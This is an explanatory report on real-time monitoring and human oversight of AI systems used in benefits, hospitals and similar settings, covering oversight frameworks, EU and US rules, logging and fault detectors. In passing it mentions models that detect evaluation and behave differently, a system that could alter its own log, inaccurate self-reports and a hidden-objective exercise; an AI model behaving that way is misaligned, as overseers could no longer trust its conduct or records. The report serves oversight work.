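# Real-time monitoring and human oversight of AI systems in sensitive deployments

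## What monitoring and human oversight involve

Government agencies, hospitals, banks and police forces use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A system may work out whether a family qualifies for housing support, or which brain scan a radiologist should open first. A deployment is sensitive when a faulty decision can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty, income or rights. A fault is any decision or action by the system that is wrong, unlawful or unsafe in the particular case. It can occur even when the software is running perfectly, for example when the system refuses a person money she is owed.

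Responsibility usually falls on two organisations. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work, as a hospital does when it buys a tool for reading scans.

Monitoring means measuring what the system does once it is in use. Software called a monitor does much of this. It examines the system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alert when a decision, or a pattern of decisions, needs attention. An alert on a decision that was fine is a false alarm. Human oversight is the work of overseers, the people an organisation assigns to watch an AI system and intervene in it. An overseer who examines individual alerts or decisions is called a reviewer. Monitoring and oversight are of little use without each other, because someone has to read the alerts, and overseers without a monitor have to guess where to look.

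Suppose a benefits agency's AI system decides 20,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong. That is 200 wrong decisions a day among 19,800 right ones. A wrong refusal letter looks just like a right one, so a reviewer reading the letters has to guess which decisions are wrong.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers find many problems by testing their systems, but a test estimates how often a system makes mistakes without identifying the people who will be affected. The hypothetical agency's system could score 99% on an accurate test, and 200 people would still get a wrong decision the next day.

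The tested rate may also not hold after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A deployed model also usually runs alongside servers, tools and other software, any of which can fail or give an attacker a way in.

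After release, a system can become less accurate because of drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer. For example, if parliament raises the income limit for a benefit in April, a system that still applies the March limit will refuse people who now qualify.

### The task and the people watching it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt at a common vocabulary for human oversight. Its twenty authors come from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

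Under this definition, oversight must be "deliberate", so it exists only where someone has the job, the training and a place in the organisation. A clerk who happens to notice a strange refusal is not providing oversight. The definition also requires effective oversight to make harm less likely and less severe, which a count of the cases reviewers opened would not show.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. Its running example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The task layer covers everything involved in reading the scan: the job itself, with its risks of missed bleeds, delay and needless treatment; the AI tool, which highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage; the radiologists and emergency doctors who act on the results; and the hospital's protocols and image archive. The oversight layer includes software that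 records diagnoses for audit or flags possible mistakes, a senior radiologist who audits decisions, and clinical safety officers who watch for drift. It also includes the channels through which a front-line radiologist can reach these people, and the time they have for oversight, which is easy to overlook when buying the software.

Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer according to what the overseers can change:

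- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, and aims to halt, modify or override them before they do harm. In the hospital, the radiologist reporting on a scan corrects the AI's finding for that patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the work around it. Senior radiologists and safety teams go through alert rates, overrides and incident reports every week or month, and they can restrict the tool or suspend it.
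- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers and regulators read audit findings, adverse-event notices and negligence claims, and can order retraining or withdraw approval.

(The paper's general definition has compliance oversight monitoring in real time. In the head-CT example it runs on periodic audits and incident reports, which seems closer to how such officers work.)

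All of them follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening, and then monitoring the effects of the intervention. Say the radiologist notices that the tool has marked a bleed where there is none. She judges that the finding could lead to harmful treatment, decides to override it, and rewrites the report. This corrects the error for one patient. She can't repair the tool herself, so if the same false finding keeps appearing in other scans, she escalates the problem to someone with more expertise or authority. A safety officer assesses how many patients the pattern could affect. A governance committee may limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

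Human oversight can fail at several points. Information about a fault has to reach the overseer in time, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action has to be available. For example, a radiologist who spots every error in a report cannot protect patients if she is not allowed to edit it.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the head-CT case. In the hiring case, writing down who does what exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers, which is some evidence that the exercise reveals gaps. They did not measure whether hospitals organised this way catch more bleeds, and they acknowledge that overseers can miss faults and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion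 of control.

### Before, during or after the decision

A separate choice concerns when the person comes in.

The most cautious arrangement, often called having a human "in the loop", has a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Even if reviewers at the invented agency spent only a minute on each of the 20,000 daily cases, they would need about 333 hours every day, and a minute is not long enough to check a benefits claim. Reviewers this rushed are likely to fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and approve nearly everything.

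Alternatively, the system acts by default while a person watches and can interrupt it (a human "on the loop"). Automated insulin delivery works this way. The pump adjusts the background dose by itself, often while the wearer is asleep, and sounds an alarm when glucose heads towards a dangerous level. The wearer can suspend the automation at any time. This arrangement protects people only if the overseer can notice a problem and act before harm occurs. It also requires a fallback, a way for the work to continue when the AI system is restricted or off. For example, air traffic controllers who switch off a faulty prediction tool still need a way to direct the aircraft already in flight.

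Checking decisions afterwards is the cheapest option, but it comes too late for some of the people affected. Unlike waiting for alerts, it can find faults that the monitor missed, if the agency picks decisions at random for full human checking whether or not the monitor raised an alert. Without an audit sample like this, nobody can estimate the monitor's catch rate, which is the share of real faults that it detects.

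These arrangements work well together in practice. The agency might hold every decision that would cut off someone's income until a person has looked at it. It could let routine approvals go through while monitoring them, and audit a sample of both kinds of decision.

Oversight is real-time if it comes soon enough to prevent the harm, even if it isn't instant. The total time needed to raise an alert, have a person examine it, and make the correction take effect must be shorter than the time between the faulty decision and the harm. A chatbot's dangerous reply to someone in crisis may leave only seconds, and a school's gun-detection camera that flags a harmless object can bring armed police to a pupil within the hour. If the benefits system wrongly stops a payment on Monday and the money is due on Friday, a reviewer who gets to the case on Wednesday is still working in real time. A hold postpones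 the decision's effect and allows more time for review, but the wait itself may harm a claimant with no other income.

### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues, who worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sort monitoring into six categories. The table gives the question behind each category and how it might apply at the fictional benefits agency.

| Category | Question | At the invented agency |
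|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Is the share of wrong decisions still 1%? |
| Operational | Does it give consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do claims get stuck when a server fails? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of good quality? | Can caseworkers tell why it refused a claim? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can forged documents get a false claim through? |
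| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Do refusal letters explain how to appeal? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do people in need stop applying? |

A system can perform perfectly in one category while failing in another. The agency's servers might answer every claim within a second all year, with every operational indicator normal, while the system kept making its 200 wrong decisions a day.

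The NIST team began the list by drafting categories from 23 papers that either described real monitoring or advanced the methods for it. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and industry. They also followed up citations and participants' suggestions, which brought the literature to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers under the same scheme.

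This makes the report a good guide to what practitioners worry about, though it focuses more on the most advanced generative systems. It does not test any monitoring method. Its main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are at an early stage, and practitioners asked repeatedly for more guidance. It is still unclear who should monitor, how often, and how to balance automated checks against human ones. The market in monitoring tools is nonetheless growing fast. A deployer that buys one should probably treat the vendor's accuracy figures as a starting point and measure the tool on its own cases.

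### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles deal directly with oversight.

Article 14 is addressed to providers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026, requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

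- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But lawmakers may lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a mistaken match can lead to someone being detained.

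The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents immediately, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them.

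Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, a number of reviewers or a maximum response time. Some of the missing detail should come from EN 18229-1, a European standard on human oversight, but the standards bodies have not finished it. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a guide to Article 14 called *Human oversight guideline*.

Late standards are also one reason none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July, kept the wording of both articles but delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include tools for deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties won't apply to systems already in use by those dates unless their design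 changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented agency were in the EU and had switched its system on in 2026, it could therefore have until then to comply.

The closest equivalent in the United States is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which covers only the federal government's own use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* describes this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect. An AI system that decides benefits claims for a federal agency would presumably count as high-impact.

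Such an agency must follow seven minimum practices. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists among them testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring with periodic human review, operator training, and human oversight in proportion to the risk. OMB also requires a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that performs below an appropriate level, and the agency must stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risk. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it gives the public no enforceable rights.

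Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document that they comply, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, and they must report any waivers to OMB and publish them. How much the rules protect people now depends a good deal on how agencies use their discretion. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the federal personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI which helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. Wilkinson (2026) reported in October, in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, that the Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses.

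## Choosing which faults to watch for and recording the evidence

Neither the AI Act nor the OMB memorandum lists the faults that a particular system can have, so each deployer has to draw up its own list, and should do so before buying monitoring software. A vendor's product measures what most customers have in common, such as response times and software errors, and an agency that starts from the product will probably watch those. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops called this the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is already available. One participant complained that each use of AI has its own logic for calculating metrics, which makes it hard to build a single monitoring platform for all of them.

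### Listing the faults

The invented benefits agency has an AI system that decides new claims, adjusts payments when someone's circumstances change, and stops payments to people who no longer qualify. It makes 20,000 decisions a day, and 200 of them are faulty. Payments go out every Friday.

Staff can begin with faults that have already happened. The agency has records of complaints and of appeals it lost, and caseworkers will remember the mistakes they used to make themselves. Welfare advisers are worth asking too, because they meet people who never complained. For each fault, staff then write down whom it could harm and how badly, whether the agency could undo the harm, and how much time would pass between the decision and the harm. A short version of the table might look like this:

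| Fault (invented agency) | Harm | Can the agency undo it? | Time to harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the payment of someone with no other income | No money for food or rent | It can repay the money, but cannot restore a lost home | Hours to a week | Hold |
| Stops the payment of someone who also has wages or savings | Strain, perhaps debt | Mostly, by paying arrears | Several weeks | Watch |
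| Refuses a new claim from someone with no income | The person stays without money | Partly | The harm has already begun | Watch, with same-day review |
| Posts a claimant's new address to a violent former partner | Physical danger | No | A day or two | Hold |
| Pays slightly too little | A small loss each week | Yes, by paying arrears | Months | Sample |
| Pays too much | A debt that the claimant must repay later | Partly, and the debt keeps growing | Months | Sample, but watch large sums |
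| Wrongly refuses one group more often than others | Many people lose money | Rarely, for those who never appeal | Weeks | Watch the totals |

The first two rows describe the same mistake by the software. It is urgent in the first case because the claimant has no other income, so the monitor needs data on whether each claimant has other income. If the agency's records don't show this, the safe assumption is that the claimant has none. A NIST participant made a similar point about knowing whether a system's users are, for example, children or doctors, which "changes the stakes".

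Another participant found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The full table should therefore name the person who acts on each fault.

The first version of the table will be incomplete. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge in their draft standard on logging for AI systems that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The agency should review the table after every serious incident and whenever the benefit rules or the model change.

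### The time budget

An alert prevents harm only if the agency can finish dealing with it in time:

**detection + waiting + review + intervention < time to harm**

Detection is the time from the decision to the alert. Waiting is the time the alert spends in a queue, and review is the time a person needs to work out what happened. Intervention lasts until the correction takes effect, which may be some time after the reviewer clicks a button.

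Suppose the system wrongly stops a payment at 9 a.m. on Monday. The agency sends its payment file to the bank at 5 p.m. on Thursday, so staff have 80 hours to put the claimant back into the file. The monitor runs overnight and raises an alert at midnight, 15 hours after the error. Review takes half an hour and reinstating the payment takes four hours, so a reviewer has to open the alert by 12.30 p.m. on Thursday, within 60.5 hours of it being raised. If the reviewers work from 9 to 5, only 19.5 of those hours are working hours.

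If the system makes the same mistake at 10 a.m. on Thursday, the file goes to the bank seven hours later. The overnight monitor would not raise its alert until seven hours after the file was sent. Even if a monitor checked each decision immediately, its alert could wait only two and a half hours.

The agency should therefore plan for the shortest time to harm and for its own slow days, such as the morning after a public holiday, because an average would hide both. The time budget also shows which step to speed up. An immediate monitor would save 15 hours in Monday's case, but if alerts usually wait a week for a reviewer, the claimant would still miss the payment.

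### Which decisions to hold, watch or sample

When a decision is held for review, the time to harm starts only when a person releases it. This works well for decisions to stop a payment, because the claimant keeps receiving money while the case waits, and the agency's main risk is overpaying some people who really had lost their entitlement. Letters to a claimant with a record of domestic violence can also wait a day for someone to check the address.

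But a hold only preserves the situation before the decision. Someone who applies with no income still has none during the hold, so holding a refusal doesn't protect her. The agency has to let the refusal go out so that she can appeal or seek help elsewhere, and have a reviewer check any alert the same day.

Holds also take a lot of staff time. At half an hour each, 100 held decisions would take 50 hours, the full working day of more than six reviewers. The agency should therefore hold only decisions that could do serious, lasting harm before staff could reliably correct them.

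Watching suits decisions where the time budget is sufficient even in bad conditions, or where holding them would itself do harm. The decision takes effect, then the monitor checks it, and staff correct any fault they confirm. How the monitor recognises a fault is a separate choice that depends on the type of fault.

Sampling is enough on its own when the harm is small and the agency can repair it later. For example, an underpayment of a few pounds a week can go uncorrected until an audit finds it. The audit sample should still include decisions that the agency holds or watches.

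Some faults fit none of these treatments. If a fault would cause permanent harm before a person could respond, and a delay would also be dangerous, the system needs an automatic safe response. If nobody can design one, the deployer should probably not use AI for that task.

### What each record needs to contain

To find out whether a decision was faulty, a reviewer needs to see what information the system had at the time and what it did. Logs, the records that software makes of events, provide this evidence.

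The EU AI Act's logging duties would apply to the agency's high-risk system on the same delayed timetable as the oversight duties. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor its product after sale and the deployer monitor the system in use.

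Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, where they include the names of the people who verified a match. A benefits agency has to decide for itself what to log, and the fault table is the natural place to start. AESIA's *Guía de registros*, the Spanish supervisor's guide to logging, recommends much the same method. The organisation goes through the measures it has adopted against each risk, decides which events it needs evidence of, and designs a record for each one.

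For the agency, one complete record might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | Case 48213, decision 2 |
| Time | Monday, 09:12:07, with the time zone |
| Input | Two copies of one payslip, and the claimant's tax record as it stood that morning |
| Model and prompt versions | Model 3.2, prompt 17 |
| Output | Stop payment: income above the limit |
| Confidence | 94% |
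| Tools called | Tax-record search, which found one job |
| Monitor results | Alert: possible duplicate income |
| Human action and reason | Reviewer 12 reinstated the payment on Tuesday at 10:40 because the system had counted a payslip twice |
| Later outcome | Paid on Friday, no appeal |

The recorded input has to be the version that the system used. If the tax office corrects its data on Wednesday, a reviewer who opens the live record on Thursday will see a decision that makes no sense. The list of tools (other programs the AI system can call on) helps locate the error. Here the tax search correctly found one job, so the system made the mistake when it added up the payslips.

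A prompt is the written instructions a language model receives with each case. A small change to the prompt, or a new version of the model, can alter thousands of decisions. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and make sure they could monitor the new features. If faults double on the day model 3.3 arrives, the agency can see the connection from the recorded version numbers.

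The confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the example, the score was 94% for a wrong decision. The agency should still record the scores so it can later check them against the audit results and find out how reliable they are.

The log should record reviewers' approvals as well as their corrections, with the reason for each. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what triggered the intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

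The record should also contain enough detail to explain the decision to the claimant, which the word "refused" alone cannot do. AESIA (2025) uses an invented aid-granting system, much like the agency's, as an example in its oversight guide. That system has to give families a plain-language explanation of why they were refused and under what conditions they would have been accepted.

The last item, the later outcome, may take months to arrive, and many people never appeal, so outcomes are hard to use as statistics. The agency should still add each outcome to the original record when it arrives.

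### Joining records from several suppliers

A single benefits decision may pass through a scanning company, a cloud host, the model's provider and a bank, each of which keeps its own logs. Participants told NIST that logging across such distributed infrastructure was difficult. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. They also cite research on systems of many AI agents, where communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

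Matching the entries by time doesn't work well. Spread over 24 hours, the agency's 20,000 decisions come about four seconds apart, so if two suppliers' clocks differ by five seconds, entries from neighbouring cases will get mixed up. It is safer for the agency to create an identifier when the case arrives and require every supplier to store it with each entry. The ISO/IEC draft requires logging functions to make events traceable across entries where this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. It also recommends timestamps whose time zone can be determined.

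A shared identifier is of little use if the supplier won't release its logs. Workshop participants said they couldn't see what third-party applications would do with their data or tell whether those applications were trustworthy. One called the problem "information asymmetry in monitoring". It affects providers too, since they may not know how customers are using a model unless the customers tell them. Legal obligations can also prevent sharing. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company isn't allowed to share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers confidentiality.

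These comments are near-verbatim notes from anonymous participants, so they are good evidence that the problems exist but do not show how common they are. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded did so largely because they could see some of the training data, and the one team without any access to it failed. Finding a hidden objective differs from checking benefits decisions, but the result suggests that skill cannot fully make up for missing information.

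The agency should deal with this before signing the contract. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, providers must describe the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs properly. The agency should also ask for its own identifier in every entry, notice before a model changes, and delivery of the logs quickly enough to fit the time budget. If a supplier takes five days to answer a request, its logs can help with an investigation but will arrive too late to correct Friday's payment.

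### Keeping the log independent, and noticing silence

If the AI system writes its own log, a single failure can both cause a faulty decision and destroy the evidence of it. A system with permission to edit files could also alter its log, and a language model's account of what it did may be wrong. The agency can avoid these problems by having its case-management software write the record, since every decision already passes through that software. The ISO/IEC draft allows the logging component and the storage to sit outside the AI system.

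The case software should save the record before the decision takes effect, in a place where the AI system cannot change or delete it. Logging can fail, for example when storage is full, and the draft standard requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles such failures. A sensible rule for the agency would be to delay any decision to stop a payment until logging works again, and to keep sending out payments it has already approved.

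Monitors can crash too, and a crashed monitor raises no alerts, which looks the same on a dashboard as a day without faults. A separate piece of software must therefore send an alert whenever a monitor stops reporting.

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short signal that the monitor sends every minute or so to show that it is running. A running monitor may still be skipping cases, so the agency should also compare the number of decisions with the number of monitor results. If there are 20,000 decisions and only 17,000 results, the monitor has skipped 3,000 decisions, and at the usual fault rate about 30 of those are faulty. The agency can also send the monitor a dummy case with a known fault every hour. If no alert comes back, the monitor is not working properly, even if it is still sending heartbeats.

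The number of alerts can also show whether the monitor is working. With 200 faults a day, even a monitor that catches only 5% of them should raise about ten correct alerts daily. If it catches each fault independently, the chance of a day with no correct alerts is less than 1 in 20,000. An empty alert queue at this agency therefore almost certainly means that something has broken, and staff should put payment stops on hold until they find out what.

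### Privacy, access and retention

Detailed logs make faults easier to find, but they also create a large new store of sensitive information. If the agency decides cases every day, it will collect about 3.6 million records in six months, many of them describing people's income, health and family life. Removing names helps only partly. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that, with AI agents, timestamps and activity details can let outsiders identify a user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing.

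The agency can reduce the risk by logging less. It doesn't need a second copy of every payslip if the log can point to a fixed copy in the case file. It can also store the list that links case identifiers to names separately. Engineers can then look for software errors without seeing the names, while a reviewer sees the full record, but only for the cases assigned to her.

AESIA recommends recording who opened the logs, their level of permission, their location and the time of access. It also suggests redundant servers and a separate copy for everyday use, so that staff don't put the original at risk. Extra copies protect the evidence, but data can leak from any of them, so the same access limits have to apply to all. Where data protection law requires the agency to assess the impact on privacy, the European Commission's text of Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's information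 about the system in that assessment.

The AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so if a cloud host controls some of the logs, neither the provider nor the deployer may have a duty to keep them. The contract should specify who must keep those logs.

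Six months may be too short a time for a benefits agency to keep its logs. If the system refuses a claim in January, the claimant might appeal in May and a tribunal might hear the case in October. An agency that deletes its logs after six months would have destroyed the record in July. It would be better to keep the core record until the time for appeals has passed and any open appeal has ended, and to delete bulky technical details sooner.

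Deletion also needs a procedure. AESIA's guide requires someone to authorise and document it, and Valín (2026) explains in *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* that the organisation must keep logs that are subject to legal proceedings until it has obtained the appropriate authorisation. The agency can test the whole arrangement with little effort by choosing a decision from five months ago and timing how long staff take to assemble its complete record, including the suppliers' parts.

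## Checking each decision as it is made

The invented benefits agency has finished its fault table and now needs software that can recognise the mistakes listed there. Some mistakes only become visible as a pattern across thousands of cases, but many others leave traces in a single decision, and a monitor can look for those within seconds.

A detector's usefulness depends on both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct decisions that it flags. If a detector at the agency catches 80% of the 200 daily faults and flags 5% of the 19,800 correct decisions, staff will receive 160 alerts about real faults and 990 false alarms each day.

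### Fixed rules and input checks

A fixed rule is ordinary code that compares a decision with a condition. The agency's rules might forbid payments above the legal maximum, or refusals based on income when the recorded income is below the limit. A rule runs in milliseconds and always gives the same result for the same decision. It also makes the reviewer's work easier, since the alert can show which condition the decision broke.

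A rule can catch a fault only if someone has thought of it in advance and can define it exactly. No simple rule can determine whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an interview. Rules also go out of date. If nobody updates the income limit in April, the rule will let wrong refusals through and raise alerts on correct payments. The people who write the rules should work from the legislation, because a rule that takes its income limit from the AI system's own settings will repeat any mistake in them.

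Input checks examine what went into the system. The simplest ones look for missing information, such as an unreadable scan or a tax search that returned nothing. Others look for values that are possible but odd, such as a monthly income of 180,000 where someone probably left out a decimal point, or two payslips with the same employer and date. The agency can also measure how much a case as a whole differs from those it has decided before, and raise an alert if hardly any resemble it. Together, these checks usually take less than a second.

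These checks miss the system's errors in ordinary-looking cases, as well as false figures that look plausible, such as 1,300 typed in place of 1,800. Their false alarms fall mostly on people with unusual lives. A fisherman who earns his whole income in three months will trigger the check every year, and if the agency delays flagged decisions, he will wait longer than other claimants each time.

### The model's own uncertainty

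Many AI models attach a probability to each possible answer, and a monitor can raise an alert when the highest probability is low. This adds almost no delay. With a language model, engineers may have to obtain a confidence score in another way. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) mentions asking the model to evaluate its own answer, and giving it several versions of the prompt and comparing the answers. The second method multiplies the computation needed.

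The scores are useful only if they are calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is that among answers with a confidence of *p*, a share *p* are correct. Suppose the agency's staff fully check 1,000 decisions in which the model reported 95% confidence. If 950 are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 880 are right, it is overconfident, and the agency can correct the score by treating a reported 95% as 88%. Doing this separately for each band of scores is called histogram binning. Other methods, such as Platt scaling, fit a smooth curve. The correction makes the scores more accurate but does not reduce the number of wrong answers the model gives.

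*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites evidence that a model's confidence scores can look well calibrated on average but be wrong for under-represented conditions. Using those scores to decide when the model should withhold an answer then harms patients with those conditions.

Selective prediction uses the scores to divide the work. The system decides a case only if its confidence reaches a chosen level, and passes the rest to people. *GLiDE* (2026) sets out the two standard measures of the result:

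**coverage** = cases the system decides ÷ all cases

**selective risk** = faults among the cases it decides ÷ cases it decides

Suppose the agency chooses 90%, and 18,000 of the day's 20,000 decisions reach that level, with 90 faults among them. Coverage is 90% and selective risk is 0.5%, half the system's usual error rate. The remaining 2,000 decisions contain the other 110 faults. Reviewers would need 1,000 hours to check them at half an hour each, and would spend most of that time on the 1,890 decisions that were already correct.

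The system's error rate also doesn't measure how well the whole arrangement works. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases sent to people doesn't show how those people handle them. If the agency's reviewers correct 77 of the 110 faults, claimants still receive 123 wrong decisions, including the 33 that reviewers missed and the 90 that nobody looked at.

Selective prediction assumes that confidence is still related to correctness as it was in the cases used for checking. The number of cases checked also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that uses a cautious upper estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate. If staff check 1,800 confident decisions and find nine errors, the observed rate is 0.5%, but a true rate of almost 0.9% is still compatible with that result at the usual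 95% confidence.

### Why a confident wrong answer passes

In case 48213, shown in the sample log record, the agency's system counted one payslip twice and stopped the payment with 94% confidence. A confidence check set at 90% would have let this decision through. The doubled income was above the limit, and the model's confidence reflected how well its answer fitted that misreading of the input.

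Perfect calibration would not have helped, because six out of every 100 decisions at 94% confidence would still be wrong, and all six would pass the uncertainty check. The check catches only cases in which the model's probabilities reflect some doubt, so the agency needs a different kind of detector for the rest.

Another approach is to let the model answer "I don't know". *GLiDE* distinguishes this from a confidence cut-off, because the model must learn when to give that answer during training, whereas a deployer can add a cut-off to any model afterwards. *OmniMed-Jev* cites research in which medical models rarely abstained when it mattered clinically.

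Instructing a model to be more cautious can reduce overconfident answers, but it can also reduce correct ones. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, gave four models 300 medical cases each, many of them with information missing. The models answered each case once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt to list the missing evidence and avoid a firm diagnosis if there was too little. According to the language model that graded the answers, unsafe overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. But on cases that did contain enough information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are no longer the newest models, but the difference between them suggests that deployers should test such an instruction on their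 own model before relying on it.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a rate chosen in advance. The decision can go ahead if the set has only one answer, but a person chooses if there are several.

Say the system can continue, reduce or stop a payment, and the agency wants the set to contain the right answer 99.5% of the time. (A target of 90% would be pointless for a system that is already right 99% of the time.) The procedure is short:

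1. Staff pick 999 recent decisions at random and establish the right answer to each.
2. For each decision, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. The result is close to 1 when the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 995th, since 995 is 99.5% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.96.
4. In every new case, the set includes each answer whose own result is 0.96 or less, meaning each answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 4%.

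| Invented case | Continue | Reduce | Stop | Answer set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 1% | 1% | 98% | Stop | No alert |
| Doubtful case | 7% | 13% | 80% | All three | A reviewer decides |
| Case 48213, payslip counted twice | 3% | 3% | 94% | Stop | No alert, though the right answer was to continue |

The method is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. But it requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the benefit rules breaks this assumption immediately, because the 999 checked decisions followed the old rules. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a finding that these guarantees are weaker than they appear when clinical data shift.

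The guaranteed rate is also an average over all cases. At 99.5%, about 100 of the agency's 20,000 daily sets could leave out the right answer, and the method doesn't ensure that those misses are spread evenly across groups of claimants. Among 1,000 claimants, all five misses could fall in the same group of 50 people, whose sets would then include the right answer only 90% of the time. Nor is the rate guaranteed separately for sets with a single answer, which are the decisions that go ahead without human review.

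### Disagreement with a second model

A monitor can also give the same case to another model and raise an alert if the answers differ. This method needs no access to the first model's internals, so a deployer can use it to check a commercial product.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tried this at Stanford on a commercial tool that detects bleeding in head CT scans. They trained five models with different designs to do the same job, ran them on 2,919 stored scans, and counted how many agreed with the tool. If disagreement from any one model counts as an alert, the models would have caught 454 of the tool's 592 errors (77%) and raised false alarms on 848 of its 2,327 correct results (36%). All five models made the same mistake as the tool on the other 138 errors, mostly on scans that showed either extremely faint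 bleeds or something that closely resembled blood.

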